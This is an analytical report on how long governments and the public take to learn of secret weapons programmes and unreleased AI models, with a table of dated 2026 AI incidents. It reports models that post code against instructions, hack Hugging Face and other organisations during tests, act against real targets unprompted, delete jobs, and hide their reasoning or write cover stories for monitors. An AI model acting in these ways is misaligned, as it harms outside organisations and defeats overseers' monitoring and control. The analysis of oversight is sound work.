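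Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat who defected in 1992, said that about 70,000 people worked on biological weapons, 40,000 of them at Biopreparat (Jonathan Tucker, *Bioweapons from Russia*, Issues in Science and Technology, 1999). These are one man's estimates, though Alibek was in a good position to know.

The programme also kept its purpose from many of its own staff. Its institutes told local people that they did civilian research, and told most employees that the work was for defence against biological attack. At Vector, an institute that studied viruses, about 30 of the 4,200 staff had clearance to know that the work was for offensive weapons. Others may have guessed, as Igor Domaradsky, a senior scientist in the programme, thought that only a child could have failed to understand its purpose.

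Foreign governments had grounds to suspect that the Soviet Union had a secret biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American officials protested several times, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found this explanation plausible. Inspectors could not check the site because American and Soviet negotiators had removed on-site verification from the British draft of the Biological Weapons Convention.

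Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, settled the matter when he defected to Britain in 1989. Leitenberg dates the defection to October, while Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates it to March. The treaty was then about 17 years old. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the programme Pasechnik described was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated.

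Even then the public did not find out, because the British and American governments preferred to press the Soviet leadership in private. Leitenberg reports that they did so as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991, without success. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, denied that the programme existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it. The military officials who ran it habitually lied to him as well. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, did not admit to it in public until 1992, 20 years after the treaty, and did so under American pressure. Yeltsin promised to close the programme and dismiss the officials who ran it, but left them in their jobs.

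Kokotajlo fears that a government could know about a dangerous AI project and keep quiet. Britain and the United States knew about an enormous treaty breach for more than two years and said little in public, partly because they did not want to weaken Gorbachev. A regulator might protect an AI company in the same way if the company was important to the economy or the armed forces. But publicity did not completely solve the problem. When Leitenberg testified in 2014, three Russian military laboratories were still closed to outsiders.

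### Rutherford, Szilard and the ten per cent

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in *The Times* and was annoyed. By his own account, he was crossing a street soon afterwards when he saw how Rutherford could be wrong. If an atom that absorbed one neutron released two, those two could split two more atoms, and the reaction would sustain itself. Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

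Rutherford was right that the experiments he was describing, which fired protons at atoms, used far more energy than they released. But he wrongly generalised from the methods he knew to methods nobody had thought of yet, much as Turing later said people did with machines. He may also have been less sure of his dismissal than he sounded. The historian John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford privately advised a senior British official to keep an eye on the subject.

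In 1939, after the discovery that uranium atoms can split, Szilard discussed a chain reaction with the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi. Szilard recalled that Fermi called it a "remote possibility" and, when Rabi asked what he meant, put the chance at ten per cent. Rabi did not dispute the estimate, but replied that ten per cent was not remote if it meant they might die of it.

Szilard also helped Albert Einstein write to President Roosevelt about the danger of an atomic bomb. When nothing happened, Szilard and his colleagues concluded that Roosevelt did not take the threat seriously, according to a history by the US Department of Energy (2010). He did, and in October 1939 he wrote back that he had set up a committee to study uranium. Nobody had shown that a bomb would work, but he was unwilling to risk Hitler being the only one to have it. Outsiders who see a government doing nothing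 about AI could likewise mistake a slow start for disbelief.

### Simon, Dreyfus and Lighthill

The best-known early mistakes in AI were overly optimistic predictions. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1985 they were still far from that. In 1958, Simon and his colleague Allen Newell had forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took almost forty.

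The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked these forecasts in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). He thought researchers were treating success on simple problems as a first step towards general intelligence, when the methods used might lead nowhere. He argued that people rely on intuition and bodily experience, which nobody can write down as rules for a machine to follow. He was right to doubt Simon's timetable, but he also scorned the chess programs of the day, and in 1967 one of them, Mac Hack, beat him. His argument has less force against systems that learn from examples, as today's frontier models do, because nobody has to write the rules for them.

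In Britain, scepticism about AI influenced research funding. The Science Research Council, which funded university research, asked the mathematician James Lighthill to assess the field. His report, published in 1973, found that AI had not achieved what its researchers had promised. One reason was the "combinatorial explosion". A program that has ten options at each step must consider 1,000 sequences to look three steps ahead, but ten billion to look ten ahead, so a method that solves a small problem may be impractical for a real one. The council cut its funding for AI, and for about a decade the research continued at only a few British universities.

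Lighthill's criticism was largely fair to the methods of his time, although later researchers found better ones. The episode also suggests that disbelief does not always leave a dangerous technology ungoverned, because people who doubt a technology slow it down when they are also paying for it. Officials who dismiss AGI today slow its development much less, because private investors pay for most frontier models.

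### A drug law that waited for deaths

In the autumn of 1937 an American company, S. E. Massengill, sold a liquid version of sulfanilamide, a drug for bacterial infections. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company checked the flavour, appearance and smell but did not test whether the mixture was safe, and no law required it to. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration could seize the medicine only because it was labelled an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. In June 1938 Congress passed a law requiring companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

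Lawmakers had known for years that untested medicines could be poisonous. A bill to strengthen the drug laws had been before Congress since 1933, but manufacturers had fought it. The 100 deaths made it much harder to side with the manufacturers. The case shows how lobbying can delay a law even when legislators know and believe the facts.

Nuclear inspections improved after a near miss, without a catastrophe. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains that inspectors originally focused on facilities that governments had declared and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. After Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite the inspections, policymakers made the system much stronger.

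Waiting for a disaster before regulating worked better for drugs than it might for AI. Doctors noticed the deaths within weeks and could trace them to a single product, and inspectors recovered most of what the company had made. If thieves copied the weights of a dangerous model, inspectors could not recover the copies.

### The selection problem

Historians can study only the secret programmes that somebody has exposed, which makes secrets look shorter-lived than they are. Suppose governments started ten secret programmes in 1990. Five came to light after eight years, and the other five are still hidden in 2026. A historian who averages the known cases will conclude that a secret programme lasts eight years. The true average is at least 22 years, because the five hidden programmes have already lasted 36.

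Zilinskas notes that Soviet-era documents on the Soviet biological weapons programme remain classified, and that the military officials who ran it have spoken about it only to deny that it existed or that its purpose was offensive. Most of what outsiders know comes from people who worked in Biopreparat, the civilian part of the programme, and their accounts reveal much less about the army's own laboratories.

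The same caution applies to claims that an oversight system works. Baker reports that the strongest nuclear inspection systems have had no known major failures, but that record would not include a violation that nobody detected.

Famous predictions are a biased sample for a different reason. Rutherford's remark and Simon's forecast are both famous because they were wrong. In 1989, many physicists correctly dismissed two chemists' claim that they had achieved nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature, but hardly anyone quotes those physicists. A few such examples can show that eminent people make mistakes in both directions, but not how often. To find out how much weight an expert's dismissal deserves, someone would have to collect predictions before the outcome was known, including the unremarkable ones, and count how many came true. Some researchers have tried this with recent forecasts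 about AI.

### A wartime state and a company

The Manhattan Project had means of keeping secrets that no AI company has. The country was at war, the government could censor the press, and reporters responded to appeals to patriotism. An AI company recruits publicly, its employees leave for competitors, and it has to persuade customers and investors that its technology is good. This makes it harder to hide a project for years.

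In other respects, secrecy is easier for an AI company. The bomb needed new factories that served no other purpose, whereas a company can train a secret model in the data centres that serve its customers. It may also need to tell fewer people. Kokotajlo expects a few dozen insiders, far fewer than the number of scientists at Los Alamos.

The most important difference may be the source of the money. Patterson had to keep asking Congress for funds, and each request gave legislators another chance to ask questions. Engel could threaten an investigation because he helped decide the army's budget. A company that funds its research privately does not have to ask legislators for money.

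## Documented cases of models and incidents the public learned of late

AI companies do not have to defend budget requests before legislators, so outsiders mostly learn about unreleased models and their failures from company announcements, accidental leaks and victims. Enough dated cases now exist to work out how long outsiders took to find out, although the companies supplied most of the dates.

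### Models that staff used first

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023, between 195 and 225 days later. In the meantime, it launched ChatGPT with an older and weaker model. Millions of people formed their first impression of modern chatbots from that model while OpenAI's staff already had its successor. These users judged what machines could do from the ones they had used, as Turing had supposed people would.

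Anthropic disclosed Claude Mythos Preview faster. According to the model's system card, staff could first use an early version on 24 February 2026. Signs during training had worried the company enough that, for the first time, it spent 24 hours checking a model's behaviour before allowing widespread internal use.

The public learned of Mythos Preview by accident 30 days later. Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files, including a draft blog post about the model, in a data store that anyone could search. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that two security researchers found the files independently, and that Anthropic confirmed the model existed when a Fortune reporter asked. Some customers were trying the model before the public knew about it.

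Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, 42 days after staff got it, and said it would give access only to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. A leak had revealed the model's existence 12 days earlier. The leaked draft already had headings and a publication date, so Anthropic probably meant to tell the public soon anyway.

Government officials knew something before the announcement, but it is unclear how much. According to the system card, the model's outside testers included government organisations, but the card doesn't name them or give their start dates. heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout* describes a call about AI safety between the US Vice President, the Treasury Secretary and technology executives about a week before the announcement. In Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos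 model due to hacking risks*, an Anthropic official said the company had also briefed the Commerce Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend banks and power plants against hackers, but gave no dates.

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark explained the briefings by saying that "the government has to know about this stuff", according to Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026). But a briefing does not let officials check what they are told. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that two weeks after the announcement, more than 40 companies and organisations could test Mythos Preview, but CISA could not.

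The gap between what staff could use and what the public could use lasted longer than the secrecy. On 28 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 to all customers. The *System Card* (2026) for that model states that Opus 4.8 does not go beyond the company's most capable model. By then, staff had been using Mythos Preview for 93 days. In June, Anthropic released a newer model of the same class in two forms, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 is for general use and has additional safeguards that block work in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The June release was the first time the public could use a model of this class, more than three months after staff got Mythos Preview.

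Anthropic's published risk assessments can miss a new model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out in February, the month staff started using Mythos Preview. The most capable model it discussed was Opus 4.6, which was already public, so readers did not learn about the model that mattered most. The company's policy requires such reports to cover a model in internal use if it could pose significant risks beyond those of public models. Anthropic apparently published the report the same day it first used Mythos Preview internally, so it isn't clear whether the company broke this rule.

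### Model 2

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic published its next Risk Report, 186 pages long, and disclosed a model it called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported that staff used the model "heavily" for coding, generating data and autonomous tasks, and that the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of the exploratory models it routinely trains without intending to release them.

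How far Model 2 is ahead depends on the measure, and the blogger thezvi (2026) collected several from the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Model 2 was 1.5 points ahead on AECI, an index of general capability that Anthropic uses, and thezvi equates that lead to about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. He concluded that Model 2 was probably several releases ahead for internal purposes. That seems too strong, because Mythos 5 is newer than Mythos Preview but scored lower on the same test, so a difference of a few points may not mean much. Anthropic described Model 2 as a "noticeable improvement" for internal work, but a smaller step than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

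*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, so these scores also roughly indicate Anthropic's internal lead over the public. For ordinary work, the public trailed by the difference between Model 2 and Mythos 5. It was further behind in biology and cybersecurity, because Fable 5 refuses tasks that the same model will do for people with fuller access.

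Anthropic did not publish the date staff started using Model 2. The report covers events up to 15 July, so the disclosure took at least 30 days. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), and this schedule allows a much longer delay. If staff had started using a model on 16 July, the day after the cut-off, and the next report came six months after the August one, the public could have waited about seven months to read about it. The trust that helps to govern Anthropic may ask for an outside review of the report but had not done so, thezvi points out, so Anthropic's figures for Model 2 are unaudited.

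### Incidents

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. On 20 July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) disclosed that the company had withdrawn the same model from internal use because of unwanted behaviour that its tests had missed. By then OpenAI had improved its safeguards and restored access for some staff.

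One of the incidents had been visible to outsiders all along. The model had posted results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, although it had been told to report them only inside the company. OpenAI quickly took down the request to add the code, but other people had already seen it and used the idea to set records in a public contest. A model made by Anthropic also built on the idea and credited it. There is no sign that any of these people knew an unreleased model had posted it against instructions, much as the neighbours of Oak Ridge could see the factories without knowing what they were for.

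OpenAI disclosed the GitHub posting at least ten weeks after it happened, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. The posting therefore happened no later than 11 May, probably before the mathematical announcement, which did not mention misbehaviour. Readers in May learned what the model could do but not that OpenAI had trouble controlling it.

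Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, waited much less time to learn who had attacked it. OpenAI's models broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, it found on 20 July that its own models were probably responsible. It told the public the next day.

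This prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs from its own past tests. On 30 July it announced that its models had hacked three organisations, starting in April. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), members of Congress stressed that Anthropic had not known about the attacks when they happened and had not released the relevant logs. Anthropic replied on 24 August, but the Office of Rep. Casar complained in a follow-up letter that the company still had not fully answered whether these three incidents were the only ones, or whether anyone had warned it beforehand.

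Anthropic disclosed a longer failure in its August report. It runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these filters were off from May 2025 to April 2026 for the contractors who rate the models' answers. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access. According to ai.rud.is, the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

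Two other cases have less complete dates. An incident on 18 June involved the Medicare portal, a website of Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government did not hear about it until 10 September. An incident during a May test of Google's Gemini model was confirmed in September.

### The dates side by side

The table counts each lag from the start of the event, or from the first internal use of a model where that date is available. A range means only the month of the event or its disclosure is available, and a dash means there is no reliable date or name. All dates are in 2026 unless the table gives another year.

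| Event | When the company knew | When a government was told | When the public learned | Who disclosed it | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI finishes training GPT-4, August 2022 | August 2022 | — | 14 March 2023 | OpenAI | 195–225 |
| Anthropic's filters off for contractors, May 2025 to April 2026 | — | — | 14 August | Anthropic | 440–470 |
| Anthropic's staff start using Mythos Preview, 24 February | 24 February | By 7 April | 26 March (leak); 7 April (announcement) | Fortune; Anthropic | 30; 42 |
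| Anthropic's models hack three organisations, from April | Late July | — | 30 July | Anthropic | 91–120 |
| Gemini test, May | — | — | September | — | 93–152 |
| OpenAI's research model posts on GitHub, by 11 May | Soon afterwards | — | 20 July | OpenAI | At least 70 |
| Australian Medicare portal, 18 June | — | 10 September | — | — | 84 (to the government) |
| Anthropic's staff use Model 2, by 15 July | By 15 July | — | 14 August | Anthropic | At least 30 |
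| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face, 11–13 July | 20 July | — | 16 July (attack); 21 July (OpenAI's part) | Hugging Face; OpenAI | 5; 10 |

The column for governments is nearly empty. Officials may have learned of more of these events in confidence, since companies can brief them without announcing it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* mentions a voluntary federal review of new models, but the review's details are not public. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether officials missed these events or knew and kept quiet, as Britain and the United States did about Biopreparat.

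A long lag does not necessarily mean that a company kept a secret, because it includes the time the company took to notice an event as well as the time it took to tell anyone. If Anthropic found its three hacking incidents no earlier than 20 July, it took at least 81 days to notice the first and at most ten days to announce them. OpenAI apparently noticed the GitHub posting quickly but took more than two months to disclose it.

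A reporting deadline can shorten only the delay after a company discovers an incident. If a law had given companies 15 days from discovery to inform a regulator, OpenAI would have had to report the GitHub posting by about 26 May, eight weeks before it told the public. Shortening the months in which Anthropic didn't know that its models were attacking real organisations would have required better monitoring. According to ai.rud.is, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of risk occurred in a kind of traffic that its monitors sampled at a rate of 0.2%. If the monitors picked exchanges independently at that rate, there would be an 18% chance that they examined at least one exchange from an incident spread over 100.

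The August report describes an AI agent that deleted a large number of computing jobs on a system with very sensitive resources. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but can't confirm this, because it was not logging that employee's use of AI. Without those logs, even a regulator with full legal powers could not have learned more than the company did.

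The first source of the news is clear in seven of the nine cases. In five, it was the company. Fortune broke the news of Mythos Preview, which it learned of because of a badly configured website, and Hugging Face reported the attack on itself but could not identify the attacker. Without the companies' own statements, the public would know little beyond an anonymous break-in and a leaked draft.

That makes the companies' candour important, and some of it is credible because it was embarrassing. Anthropic gained nothing obvious by disclosing that it had left filters against biological weapons off for eleven months. thezvi thinks Anthropic revealed a good deal that it did not have to, assuming it did not leave out the worst, an assumption nobody outside the company can check.

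### What the lags can support

The models in the table are good evidence that companies have internal leads, but the size of those leads varies widely. OpenAI had GPT-4 for more than six months before releasing it. The public waited more than three months for a model of the same class as Mythos Preview. Model 2 was ahead of Mythos 5 by about a month on one measure, and nobody outside Anthropic can say how long that lead will last. GPT-4 fits Kokotajlo's guess that three to nine months pass between a capability's arrival and its announcement, but Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in six weeks, or a little longer counting from the end of training.

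The number of days a company keeps a model secret is a poor measure of how much capability it has hidden. If capability doubled every four months, it would grow by a factor of about 1.3 in 42 days. But Mythos Preview was a larger jump than most. In a test of attacks on the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 produced two working attacks in several hundred attempts and Mythos Preview produced 181, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. Hiding a jump like this for six weeks could matter more to the public than hiding a minor improvement for a year.

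Averaging the lags would be a mistake, because the table omits cases that nobody has disclosed, as with secret government programmes. It also omits recent cases that take long to surface. An event on 13 July with a lag of 84 days would have come to light in early October, but with a lag of 150 days it would still be hidden on 4 December. The table can include July events only if they came to light within about five months, so the summer's short lags don't show that companies are becoming more open.

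Comparing companies is risky for a related reason. Anthropic accounts for four of the nine rows, and three of those come entirely from its own announcements. Because it publishes long reports on its own failures, it looks worse here than a company that investigates less or says less. A developer with no rows may be careful or may not have looked for failures.

### Is "too dangerous to release" publicity?

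When a company calls its own model too dangerous to release, it also advertises the model's power. Sceptics can reasonably ask whether Anthropic exaggerated what Mythos Preview could do, especially as one of the company's founders had already been through a similar episode.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 and withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it to produce convincing false news. Some researchers thought this wise, and others called it a publicity stunt. OpenAI released larger and larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, after the harms it feared had not appeared. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the gradual release before Congress. The engineer Chip Huyen thought that the delay did little good because others could easily replicate the work, but that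 it might set a useful precedent.

GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, but that doesn't prove that OpenAI's warning about it was insincere. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi writes that OpenAI did not know what it had and that caution was reasonable at the time. Still, the episode gave people grounds to discount the next such warning.

In 2026, Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that would have let an attacker crash any machine running it. That flaw now has a patch, so there is evidence for this claim beyond Anthropic's word. On a benchmark of known flaws in real software, the model reproduced 83.1%, compared with 66.6% for Opus 4.6.

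The larger claim was harder to check because about 99% of the flaws had no patch when Anthropic announced them, and publishing the details would have helped attackers. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* (2026) noted that Anthropic had not yet reported how many of the flaws anyone had validated. The Firefox result was less alarming than it sounds. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* explains that the test covered only one of the browser's layers of defence, that the attacks would not have taken over anyone's computer, and that most of the successes relied on two flaws that have since been fixed.

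Programmers outside Anthropic had also noticed AI getting better at finding security flaws. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of Linux, said that AI-generated reports of such flaws had been laughably bad until they suddenly became good. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, was spending hours a day on these reports. Their experience makes Anthropic's claims more plausible, but it concerns AI tools in general and doesn't show that Mythos Preview was much better than other tools.

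Withholding a product is persuasive evidence of concern only if the company gives something up. Understanding AI suggests that Anthropic may not have given up much. It was short of computing power and had already cut customers' usage limits at busy times, and Mythos Preview was expensive to run. Those who got access paid five times the price of Opus 4.6. Keeping the model from the general public also made it harder for rivals to learn from it. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told Axios that the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available, so withholding it looks like less of a sacrifice.

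None of these motives shows that the model was safe. A company can hold back a dangerous model partly because it lacks spare computers, and also enjoy the publicity. The programmer Simon Willison roughly agreed, writing that such a warning is "a great way to build buzz" but that he expected the caution was justified this time. Anthropic's own staff also played down how special the model was. Graham expected other companies to release similar models within six to 18 months, and Clark told a conference that Mythos was not a "special model", according to Fortune (2026). These statements would be odd if the company only wanted to impress customers, though they make its warning to everyone else more urgent.

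The most independent evidence came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, it ran one challenge 122 times with several models, including Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. According to ai.rud.is, the testers had removed the normal safeguards and deliberately allowed internet access. In ten of the runs, models acted against real targets on their own initiative. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious, a model tried to insert malicious code into open-source software but aimed at the wrong target.

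These tests confirmed that a model of this class, without its safeguards, will sometimes try to harm real organisations when nobody has asked it to. The finding is hard to dismiss as Anthropic's marketing, since a government ran the tests and the results led the company to raise its estimate of risk. The tests did not confirm that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in April, or show what Fable 5 would do with its safeguards on. They also can't establish that Mythos 5 was more dangerous than OpenAI's model without the number of runs for each, because 17 actions in 100 runs would be a lower rate than two in ten.

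## Testimony from employees and leaks

Employees of an AI company know things that it doesn't publish. The company chooses which models to describe in system cards and which test results to include. Staff may also know about other models, tests that went badly, whether people follow the safety rules in practice, and who objected to a decision and was overruled. Saunders, for example, told the Senate in 2024 that for long periods he and hundreds of other OpenAI engineers could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen GPT-4.

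### What keeps employees quiet

AI companies normally require their staff to sign confidentiality agreements, which forbid them to reveal what they learn at work. People who sign a non-disparagement agreement also promise not to criticise the company, so they may have to keep quiet even about facts that are already public. Employees receive much of their pay as equity, a share in the company that they earn, or "vest", over several years. While the company is private, they can usually sell their shares only when it arranges a sale, so it can punish critics by excluding them from the sale.

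Under trade-secret law, a company can also sue people who reveal valuable information that it has tried to protect. Since 2016, US law has made an exception for an employee who confidentially reports a suspected violation of the law to a government official or a lawyer. The exception doesn't cover someone who talks to a journalist, or who reports something dangerous but legal.

The need to keep training methods from rivals and thieves justifies some of these restrictions, but not stopping former staff from criticising the company.

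### OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement that barred them from acknowledging it existed. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, putting nearly $2 million at stake, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

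The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox on 17 May. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the threat to do so. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that allowed OpenAI to take back vested equity. Within a week of her first story, OpenAI had released most former employees from the agreements and promised not to take back their equity.

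Piper could challenge Altman's account because she had documents as well as witnesses. The affair also revealed that some former employees had signed away their right to criticise OpenAI, so the fact that few had done so publicly in earlier years does not show that they had little to complain about.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them did not give their names. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

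- not to use non-disparagement agreements, or threats to equity, to stop people from raising concerns about risk;
- to set up an anonymous way of reporting such concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert body;
- to let staff criticise the company openly, provided that they protect trade secrets;
- not to punish anyone who makes confidential information about risks public after other channels have failed.

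The last request was the most radical because it would have let employees decide when the company's own process had failed. The letter was not binding, but legislators later took up parts of it.

Employees still have reason to be careful. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said that she had discriminated against a male colleague and that her objections played no part in the firing. She denies the accusation. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove such a firing was retaliation, and that other employees will decide for themselves why it happened.

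### Resignations and a letter in 2026

Axios reported in *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) that an Anthropic researcher resigned in February 2026, partly to write poetry about "the place we find ourselves", and that an OpenAI researcher left the same week over ethical concerns. A former member of OpenAI's safety staff has since called the company's safety culture broken and wants Silicon Valley to learn from safety experts in aviation and nuclear engineering. Giving up a well-paid job is good evidence that someone is sincerely worried, but outsiders can learn very little from it about what the company's models can do.

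More than 1,100 people had signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier* when it came out on 28 July 2026. Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026) puts the number at 1,386, all employees of frontier AI companies, including Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for controlling the pace of AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said they wanted the ability to pause in case it became necessary.

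The Right to Warn signatories were challenging their employers, whereas in 2026 an Anthropic employee could sign alongside her chief executive. Signing in 2026 therefore took less courage and is weaker evidence of how strongly each person felt. The number of signatories still shows that more than a few disgruntled people are worried. But the letter disclosed no facts about unreleased models, and an executive can sincerely want the whole industry to slow down while his own company continues at full speed.

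### The Axios report of 24 November

On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported more specific claims in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, citing more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. They said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning completely or wrote a false "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them.

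According to these sources, many employees no longer believed that such models could be released safely. Some thought the problem had a technical solution that nobody had yet found. Others wanted the companies to stop training new models. A third option under discussion was to deploy future frontier models only internally, which would make the internal lead permanent. Several employees also thought executives no longer grasped how serious the risks were, and feared that they would put profit first.

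The sources blamed part of the problem on reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model tries many approaches and is rewarded when it passes a test. A model can earn the reward by cheating, and more capable models are better at finding ways to cheat, including ways around safety rules. Mills did not report that either company had reached AGI, and by her account internal models did not yet far surpass people in virtually every field.

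In the replies that Mills quoted, neither company denied the main claims. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. These replies are consistent with the sources being right, but a company may also decline to argue about models it doesn't want to discuss.

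Politicians reacted within a day. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly called for safeguards and independent examiners inside the companies, Senator Brian Schatz said leaving the matter until next year was indefensible, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted an immediate pause in advanced AI development. Representative Greg Casar wanted the public to hear from the employees directly, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. All are Democrats except Sanders, an independent who votes with them.

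Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which sells the chips these models run on. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are* (2026) reports that he called such fears a distraction and no reason for regulation, although he also said that laboratories would have to shut down if their models proved unsafe.

### How far other evidence supports the claims

There is good evidence for the claim that the companies have more powerful unreleased models. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used a research version of Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that the communities behind Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step, and Mathlib, its mathematics library, said they had verified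 the proof. OpenAI disclosed in September that an unreleased model more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, then its best public model, had also proved a major result, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

A checked proof means outsiders don't have to trust the company about the mathematics. It doesn't show how much of the work humans did, how far behind the public models are at other tasks, or whether the model is safe. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so the gap may have been smaller by the time Mills's report came out.

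The evidence also shows that containment has failed several times, which is a much weaker claim than that control is impossible. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. In September another internal system used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. On 18 November it confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety criteria. Anthropic temporarily suspended some tests in which models had internet access. Nobody outside the companies has seen evidence that would justify calling control impossible.

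Evidence from a public model and a named researcher gives some support to the claim about hidden reasoning. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than its predecessors at avoiding monitoring. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for flaws in its safety methods, wrote that checking models for bad goals "is starting to get really hard", according to Axios' *AI creators race to understand their creations* (2026). But readers have only Mills's sources as evidence of deliberate cover stories in unreleased models.

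Two days before Mills's report, Pachocki confirmed part of the debate about stopping when he publicly proposed a limit on the most powerful systems until people have reliable ways to control them. The weakest claim is that "many" employees think the models can't be released safely, because nobody has published a survey of employees. If the two companies had 10,000 employees between them and only 1% held this view, those 100 people would still be enough to supply four reports of this kind.

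A report with many sources may also rest on fewer independent observations than it appears to. If ten people heard about the same failed test at the same meeting, their accounts amount to one observation. Mills also says some of the people who described the debates were outside the companies. People who agree to talk to a journalist about danger are likely to be more worried than their colleagues.

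Financial interests could bias the sources' testimony in either direction. Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, and they fell below their initial price in early trading on the day of Mills's report, though the report may not have caused the drop. An employee who owns shares has a reason not to alarm investors, which makes her warning more believable. But she may also expect talk of an extraordinarily powerful model to raise the share price. Readers can't tell which sources held shares or which ones already wanted AI development to stop.

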